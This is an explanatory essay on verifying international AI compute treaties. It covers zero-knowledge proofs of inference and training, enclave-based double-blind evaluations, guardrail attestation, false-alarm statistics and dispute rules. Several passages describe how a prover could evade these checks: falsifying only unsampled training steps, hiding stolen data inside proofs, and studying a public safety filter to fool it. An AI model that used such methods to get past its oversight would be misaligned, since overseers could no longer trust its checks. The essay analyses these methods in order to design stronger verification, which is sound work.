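A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly give a false total for the second step. The error then carries through to the end, where the check against the commitment reveals it. Solberg's system picks each x from about 10³⁷ possible values. Each step halves the number of terms, so summing a million numbers takes 20 steps. The prover can also work without a live verifier by deriving each random number from a hash of everything sent so far.

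Sumcheck alone doesn't keep the data secret, because its messages depend on the trace. A zero-knowledge proof adds random masks, much as the neutron protocol for warheads hides the secret bubble count. Solberg's proofs lack these masks, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights. A treaty verifier who demanded 3,200 proofs a day would have the weights within a week.

The whole-number arithmetic also changes the model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion weights, chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. The prover would have to use this altered version in its service, or the proofs would cover answers its customers never received.

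### What proofs of inference cost

As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 preprint reported 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one processor core. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights.

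The largest model handled so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Anthropic built the system that handles it, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the system on 2 November.

| System | Weights in the model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | 8 billion | one processor core | 0.007 tokens a second |
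| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | one H100 | 53 tokens a second |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens a second |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | one H100 | 110 tokens a second |

The last model is less of an outlier than its size suggests, because the computation needed for a proof depends mostly on the weights that each token uses. The speeds are also for proofs of different statements. Solberg proves every token of a reply, including the random choice of each one. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the most likely token that follows. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a follow-up that aims to prove whole replies for commercial services.

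Solberg's fuller statement would be valuable under a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues found that the largest leak in their gateway design was the prover's freedom to steer a model's random token choices. Using a seed that the prover didn't choose and arithmetic that has only one correct result removes that freedom.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB and can be checked in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, after which the prover can serve about 16 million requests. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, and one for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents.

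If proving a computation takes 72 times as much GPU time as running it, a data centre that proved everything would spend 72 of every 73 GPU-hours making proofs. Serving 1,000 requests a second, each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 9,300 H100s for the proofs alone.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to show that the declared starting weights, data and settings lead through every step to the final weights. It must therefore cover the backward pass and the weight updates as well as the forward pass.

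*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports running times for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. For a 512-token challenge, proving the operations it covered took 15.7 seconds on the smallest model and 130.6 seconds on the largest. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model. At that rate, each commitment to a trillion-weight model would take about a day and a half.

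Proving all 17 trillion tokens of the training run in the earlier example would take about 137,000 years on the same equipment, even at the speed measured for the 13-billion-weight model. Proving a whole frontier run would require enormous improvements in cryptography, so a practical system would have to check random steps. As with any sampled record, a prover could then escape detection by falsifying only a few steps.

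Ansari lists proofs of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. How much their immaturity matters depends on the treaty. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training, and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Today's proofs are better suited to verifying a pause. Verifying a training limit of 10²⁶ operations would require proofs of training or a trusted counter.

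### Double Blind Evals

An enclave, another name for a TEE, can hide two parties' secrets from each other. Evaluators want to keep their test questions private because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores meaningless, and developers won't hand over their models' weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave in *Double Blind Evals* to test an AI model with questions that its owner never saw.

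The protocol, which uses the open-source software PySyft, works as follows.

1. The model's owner publishes a mock version of the model, which the evaluator uses to develop the test.
2. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. It can also switch the enclave off, but gets no other privileges.
3. Both parties request a signed hash of the software inside and compare it with the software they agreed to trust.
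4. They send the weights, the questions and their programs to the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. Each party reviews the other's program, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties chose and shuts down.

The fifth step is difficult because the programs themselves may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. The enclave certifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The reviewer can't read the hidden code but knows that it can't copy the questions.

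In the main trial, a non-profit auditor called AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The whole test ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation's frontier-class model had been tested in this way with another's closed test. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

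The main result is that the two sides were willing to take part. Trask and colleagues report no test scores or speed measurements, and their figure for overhead, under 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. Asad and Grunseid measured 1.5–3% for well-configured inference on newer chips, which makes that figure believable. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

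The trial also fell short of the protocol. Google couldn't remove all its proprietary code from the software that runs Gemini, so AVERI agreed to accept some code that nobody could inspect or match against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't independently reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report. These arrangements were reasonable for an auditor worried about accidental leaks, but a state that suspected deliberate cheating couldn't accept them.

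If the hardware came from a neutral source, the same protocol could produce a treaty verdict. The verifier could supply a secret test for dangerous abilities and receive only a pass or fail, and the prover could not prepare the model for the questions.

### Trust, keys and undeclared work

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | the mathematics, a hash function and the checking program | the chipmaker, its keys, the physical protection and the software inside |
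| Added cost of inference | 41 to 94 times the original computing | 1.5–3% when well configured |
| Largest published test | 400 billion weights, in windows of 1,024 tokens | one H100 for the two-sided evaluation, eight GPUs in speed tests |
| Effect of a leaked key | Sable and FlashProve have no signing key to steal | forged results and exposed secrets |
| Undeclared work on other chips | not covered | not covered |

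An important political advantage of a proof is that the verifier needs no device in the prover's building. The prover makes the proof with its own software on its own chips, and the verifier checks it at home with a program that its experts can read or write. This avoids most of the conflict between certification and authentication that delayed the nuclear instruments.

An enclave shifts trust to companies. Trask and colleagues argue that a user is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude. Under a treaty, both companies might be subject to the prover's government. Researchers with physical access to servers have also already forged attestation reports. Someone with a leaked key could imitate an enclave, receive the other party's secrets and sign any result. The chipmaker could revoke the key afterwards, but the secrets would already have been exposed.

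Proofs can also fail badly, because a mistake in the checking program might let a prover "prove" something false without leaving any physical trace. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to establish that the FlashProve protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones and hides the weights. According to Pogorelec, the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so a person still has to compare them. Two rival states could each write a checking program and require that both programs accept a proof.

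With either method, a party can produce a valid proof about a model other than the one it actually uses. Neither method can show that no other computation took place. Lui notes that proofs and sampled re-execution both need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. Those measures would have to be power meters, bandwidth caps, network taps and inspections.

### Combining the two

Proving only a sample of the work keeps the amount of computation manageable. Suppose a data centre commits to all its traffic and the verifier challenges 3,200 records a day. At FlashProve's speed, a proof for each 1,024-token record would take about nine seconds, so the day's proofs would take about eight hours on a single H100. The secure facility that Cankaya and colleagues want for re-running declared work would need to do much less work, and the prover wouldn't have to open the records there.

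However, the proofs could carry hidden messages. The random masks that protect the prover's secrets could also disguise stolen data or the results of forbidden work. At 18.78 MB each, 3,200 proofs a day add up to 60 GB, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in 17 days. The parties could check the proofs inside the data centre and let only the verdict leave, but then both would have to trust the computers that did the checking.

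Other researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a small model into layers and proves each one separately, with about 7 KB of proofs per layer, so a verifier with limited resources can check only some of the layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to the whole trace and then reveal only a few connected values. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. The revealed data includes some of the model's weights, so rivals could have an enclave receive it and report only whether the values are consistent. If the enclave's key leaked, only a small part of the model would be exposed.

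Cryptography could also handle the last step of an operation count. The prover could publish a commitment to the flexHEG interlocks' list of chips and operation counts, then prove that the counts add up to less than 10²⁶ without revealing the list. For 10,000 chips, the list would be about 280 KB. Solberg can prove the equations for hashing 64 bytes in 2.8 microseconds, so those for the whole list would take about 12 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to commit to the trace. This is far less time than proving the training itself would take, but the interlocks would still have to report correct counts.

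Hardware can also handle a small critical step. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an enclave runs a public safety filter around a private AI agent and signs a statement that the filter handled each answer. The user can recognise the filter's hash without seeing the agent. Running inside the enclave added 25–38% to response times, and checking a signature took five milliseconds. The system detected every simulated attempt to change the filter, the answer or the signed statement.

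The same arrangement could run a treaty's checker on a secret workload, but it would have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer can study a public filter and learn to fool it. One filter they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the enclave would have signed its wrong answers along with its correct ones.

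## Handling a failed or disputed verdict

A treaty needs rules for what happens after a checker reports a fail, or when an expected report doesn't arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals but left out dispute settlement and penalties, because they studied only the technical mechanisms. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), covers both. It is a complete treaty with commentary on each article. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed ceiling, and requires approval for runs above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of such an agreement, and the drafters accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

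### What the draft agreement provides

The draft creates a technical body that runs the inspections and an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body.

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The monitoring can combine inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of the work being run, and reruns of that work. Scher and colleagues don't expect to rely on the chips at first, because they think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Inspectors would therefore need constant access until better technology exists.

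If the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, even without proof of a breach, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. The draft also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely when it can't verify compliance.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any state can raise a concern about another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, but the proposal shortens this because AI changes quickly. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the accuser can ask the Council to investigate or to order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the order. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

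This is fast for diplomacy but slow for enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If the accuser waits for an explanation before requesting an inspection, the accused can take up to six days, even if the Council decides instantly. In six days, 10,000 H100s at peak speed can perform 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the ceiling.

A state with "credible evidence" of a serious breach may also act alone. The draft calls this a protective action and allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the Council reviews the action.

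The draft doesn't define credible evidence or specify how much weight a machine's verdict carries, so it's unclear whether a fail from a checker would justify an attack or only a question. It also sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't specify who decides when the two states disagree about whether a device worked properly. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes, where negotiators could settle these points.

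The consensus rule is a bigger problem because the Council can't act without consensus. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre, a finding against itself or an order to switch off its chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the commission overseeing the US-Russian START treaties also decides by consensus, and that Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023. If the Council deadlocked under the AI draft, the accuser would have to accept the situation or act outside the Council.

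### What a fail or a missing report can mean

A breach is only one explanation for a fail. The table lists the main causes and the evidence that could identify each one.

| Cause | What the verifier receives | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the rule | a valid fail, or nothing if the prover blocks the report | logs, a rerun of the work, an inspection |
| False alarm | a valid fail | a different kind of sensor, a rerun of the work |
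| Broken hardware | a fail, a damaged report or nothing | the faulty part, and whether faults are unusually frequent |
| Tampering | anything, including a valid pass | the casing, the seals and the device's history |
| Expired key or certificate | a report that fails the signature or certificate check | the expiry date, and a new report with a valid key |
| Disputed update | a valid verdict from a version of the checker that one state rejects | the version's hash and the record of which parties approved it |

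Treating these six cases alike would be unfair to an honest prover. A verdict format could have separate results for "the work broke the rule", "the device could not finish the check" and "the device detected tampering". Each extra result reveals a little more to the verifier, and a cheating prover would try to get the least serious one. The parties would therefore need to set a limit on unfinished checks and, once it is reached, investigate them as they would failures.

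States need to agree in advance on a rule for disputed updates, since both sides might be acting honestly. If a treaty requires k of n parties to sign each update, the signatures show which version is valid but not whether the new version is accurate. A state that suspects a flaw could run the old and new versions on the same records, which would narrow the dispute to the cases where the results differ.

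### How often an alarm is right

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common violations are, as well as on the accuracy of the test. Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Those rates apply to 30-second recordings, but suppose that they held for whole workloads, and that 1% of workloads broke the rule. Among 10,000 workloads:

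- 100 break the rule, and the test flags about 99 of them.
- 9,900 are permitted, and the test flags about 303 of them.

The test raises about 402 alarms, and 99 of them are correct, which is 24.6%. Three out of four accusations would be false, although the test is right about 97% of the time. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of workloads that break the rule, s is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

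A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. The table assumes that both tests have the same error rates, and its last column assumes that the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms.

| Workloads that break the rule | One alarm | Two alarms, unrelated mistakes | Two alarms, half of the false ones repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 99% | 88% |
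| 1% | 25% | 91% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 51% | 6% |

A successful treaty would probably be in the bottom row or below it, because most states would comply most of the time. Even after two independent alarms, the chance of a real violation would then be only about 50%.

A single alarm proves nothing, but a verifier can learn more from the number of alarms across a facility. The classifier usually flags about 306 of 10,000 honest chips by mistake, and it would flag about 1,264 if 1,000 of those chips started training. That increase is far too large to be chance. The weak point is the baseline, because an honest operator could cause a similar increase by switching to inference that resembles training.

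Mathematics can't determine how many false accusations a treaty should tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article on the 1963 test-ban talks, describes a similar difficulty. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two governments argued over the number of inspections, with the Americans wanting seven a year and the Soviets offering three. Daley argues that governments, not seismologists, chose both numbers, based on political judgements about how much uncertainty they could accept.

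The AI draft would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. With 303 false alarms for every 10,000 workloads, a treaty would need ways to clear almost all of them that are less demanding than an inspection.

### From repeat check to inspection

The draft includes reruns, several kinds of measurement, and inspections, but it doesn't say what order to use them in. A sensible order would start with the steps that reveal the least about the prover's work.

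One option is to repeat the check on a different device, using the same checker and the same records. This takes minutes and would expose a faulty processor or an expired key. It wouldn't expose a flaw in the checker, because the second run would repeat the error. If the classifier's errors were random, three alarms in a row on new recordings of the same work would be right 99.7% of the time, using the 1% figure above. But errors often come from the type of work. Kimpson found that one published classifier labelled every window of prefill, an ordinary part of inference, as training, so repeating that check would have produced a false alarm every time.

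The verifier can consult a second sensor, which should measure something different from the first so that the same unusual workload is less likely to fool both. Gargiulo and Kulp's power-cable probe could supplement the chip's own counters. The probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 times a second, so the verifier would need a separate meter for the chip's steady power draw.

The second sensor must already have been recording when the disputed work ran. A probe that inspectors install after an alarm measures only what the prover chooses to run next. Kimpson used continuous recordings because a prover might start and stop forbidden work within hours of declared work. Recording 10,000 chips continuously at the probe's full rate, with two bytes per sample, would produce about 17 petabytes a day. Keeping one sample in 256, which barely reduced the probe's accuracy, would cut this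 to about 68 terabytes. The prover could store the recordings and give the verifier their hashes, so neither side could change them later.

The prover has to open the sealed logs by producing the data behind the disputed hashes. In the gateway design of Cankaya and colleagues, both sides can record when each hash arrives, so they can't easily disagree about when something happened. The prover must keep the data and any encryption keys for as long as the agreement requires.

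The treaty needs a time limit for challenges and an allowance for lost data. Without the allowance, a failed hard drive would count as a violation. If the allowance were too generous, a cheating prover could lose the records that incriminated it. Choosing the challenged records at random limits this, since the prover can't know which files it will need to lose. In a dispute over a particular alarm, though, the verifier wants specific records, and their loss should count more heavily than the loss of randomly chosen ones.

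The declared work can be re-executed in a neutral facility, which checks whether it gives the recorded results and whether it was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Tlaie Boria for such a facility instead of designing one themselves. In that proposal, the prover replays the challenged work inside a facility built on confidential computing, with controls on what leaves.

| Rerun matches the records | Work was allowed | Likely meaning |
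|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a false alarm, unless the chips also did undeclared work |
| Yes | No | a breach |
| No | Yes, as declared | a false declaration, missing settings or rounding differences |
| No | No, as declared | a breach that the prover has admitted in its own declaration |

The case in the third row would cause the most argument, because an honest prover who forgot to record one software setting might fail to reproduce its own results. The parties could reduce this risk by routinely rerunning some work long before any dispute, so that both know how often honest reruns fail.

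Rerunning a sample of 3,200 pieces of work that each lasted 30 seconds on one chip takes only about 27 chip-hours. Supplying the inputs is harder. If a chip was working with thousands of others, its calculation depended on data they sent it, which a gateway at the edge of the building doesn't record. The facility would have to rerun the whole group's work or use logs of the internal traffic.

The facility also has to be neutral in practice. Many states would refuse to put it in a third country, because that would move the prover's secrets abroad. It could instead be a guarded room at the prover's site, with computers from both states that must produce the same result. A state that expected to lose could make its own computer give a different result, so the treaty would need a rule for a third test on equipment that neither state supplied.

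Inspectors can examine seals, open suspicious devices and count chips at the site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside data-centre staff and can question them. The MIRI draft adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, whose evidence doesn't depend on the hardware.

Under the draft, officials may watch a suspected site and search departing vehicles during the 24 hours before the prover must let inspectors in. That would make it hard to remove racks of chips, but an operator can delete a model's weights in minutes. An inspection is therefore much more useful if the prover has already committed to its logs.

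The AI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if the whole Council agrees. The convention's rule would be hard to copy with a Council of two, because neither member alone could gather the three-quarters needed to block a request, so every request would succeed. The limit of 20 inspections a year would then be the main protection against abuse. Even a good rule may go unused, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

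### Who has to prove what

A prover could win any dispute by refusing to reveal its workload if the accuser had to prove a breach. But putting the burden of proof on the prover would let a rival use false alarms to extract secrets. Nuclear safeguards put much of the burden on the inspected state. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, without having to show that the state built a weapon.

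Inspectors first report to the Director General, who takes the matter to the Board. The Board has 35 member states and can decide by majority vote. It calls on the state to correct the problem and reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Its samples didn't match the country's declaration of how much plutonium it had separated, and other states had supplied intelligence about undeclared activity. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council without anyone having seen inside the sites. North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop it.

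The process can also be slow. Iran's undeclared nuclear work became public in 2002, but the Board didn't make a formal finding of non-compliance until September 2005. Three years would be too long for a compute treaty. The treaty would also face the same obstacle in the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

In the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States accused Russia of a violation but withheld the evidence. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, but it didn't publicly identify the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American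 officials stayed away, arguing that looking at a parked missile couldn't reveal its range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could settle the question. The United States left the treaty that August.

A hardware verdict could help in this kind of dispute because the accuser can show anyone a signed failing verdict without exposing a spy. But the evidence is persuasive only if the accused accepted the device beforehand. A state that learned of a breach through espionage would still have to either reveal its source or make an accusation that others can't check. The draft lets states share intelligence confidentially with the technical body, but it requires the body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, so an American source in a Chinese data centre would have little protection.

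The draft splits the burden of proof between the accuser and the chip owner. It assumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser has to show that the development happened but doesn't have to prove intent. The owner has to let the technical body verify how the chips are used in order to keep them running. This is reasonable because switching chips off can be reversed, unlike a military strike. Doubt could be enough for a temporary restriction, while a lasting penalty would require evidence confirmed by a rerun and an inspection.

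A refusal to open the records is evidence of cheating, but its strength depends on how many honest states would also refuse. If 90% of the cheats and 30% of the honest provers among the 402 alarms above refused, that would be about 89 cheats and 91 honest provers, so only about half of the refusals would come from cheats. If the neutral facility protected secrets so well that only 1% of honest provers refused, about three honest provers would refuse, and 97% of refusals would come from cheats. These percentages are invented, but they show why better privacy would make accusations fairer.

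Military data centres would probably have the highest rate of honest refusals. The draft allows less foreign access to sensitive facilities and more automated checks, so verdicts would matter most at the sites where they were hardest to confirm. One option is to let the owner either open the records or switch off the disputed chips until both states accept another method.

### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

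Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include reruns of declared work. They argue that complete shutdown is reliable even when monitoring isn't, because an operator can cut a facility's power from one place. Under a treaty, the operator is usually the accused, so shutdown works only if the operator cooperates or somebody else controls the switch.

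An automatic switch would be fast and wouldn't depend on a vote, but it would turn every false alarm into a penalty. Suppose each chip shut down whenever Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged a 30-second window. If errors were independent, an honest chip would get through an hour's 120 windows without an alarm with probability 0.9694¹²⁰, or about 2.4%, so almost 98% of honest chips would shut down within an hour. Real errors cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer chips would shut down, but those running that work would do so repeatedly.

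Automatic penalties would also let anyone who could trigger false alarms disable a rival's data centres. Aarne and Petrie's two-processor device has this weakness, because either bloc can make it lock down. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters. They suggest it to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, but leave it out of the treaty text. Using such a switch after a single alarm would be reckless if three out of four alarms were false.

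Human decisions can also be crude. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks), says two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for technical or business reasons. Rasser argues for a permanent institution to examine the claims behind such decisions. Rasser answers the objection that companies or politicians would capture it by saying that companies' unvalidated claims already determine the outcome without one. This case was domestic, but the lack of a middle option resembles a gap in the treaty draft. If the Council is deadlocked, an accuser can still impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, but neither would quickly stop the disputed chips.

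A temporary slowdown could fill that gap. The draft already lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips. After a confirmed alarm, a network switch could automatically reduce the links between pods of 128 chips to the 125 KB/s cap discussed earlier. Customers could keep using finished models, but large training runs would stop. A single pod of H100s would still need about 90 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, which leaves time for an explanation and an inspection. An honest developer in the middle of a permitted training run would lose some time but could resume from its last saved weights.

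People would then decide whether to lift the restriction or impose a penalty. They would also need a rule for a deadlock. If the restriction ended automatically after 30 days, a guilty state would only have to stall until then. If it lasted until both states agreed to lift it, the accuser could keep a rival's research restricted on the basis of a doubtful alarm. A compromise would be to keep the restriction until the accused had completed the rerun and admitted inspectors, then end it automatically, without needing the accuser's consent.

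The draft provides no compensation for an honest state whose chips were restricted by mistake. A payment from a common fund would make false alarms easier to accept and give the parties a reason to improve the checker. They should also record how each dispute ended. After a few hundred cases, they could replace the laboratory error rate with one measured in working data centres, although the new rate would count undetected cheats as honest.
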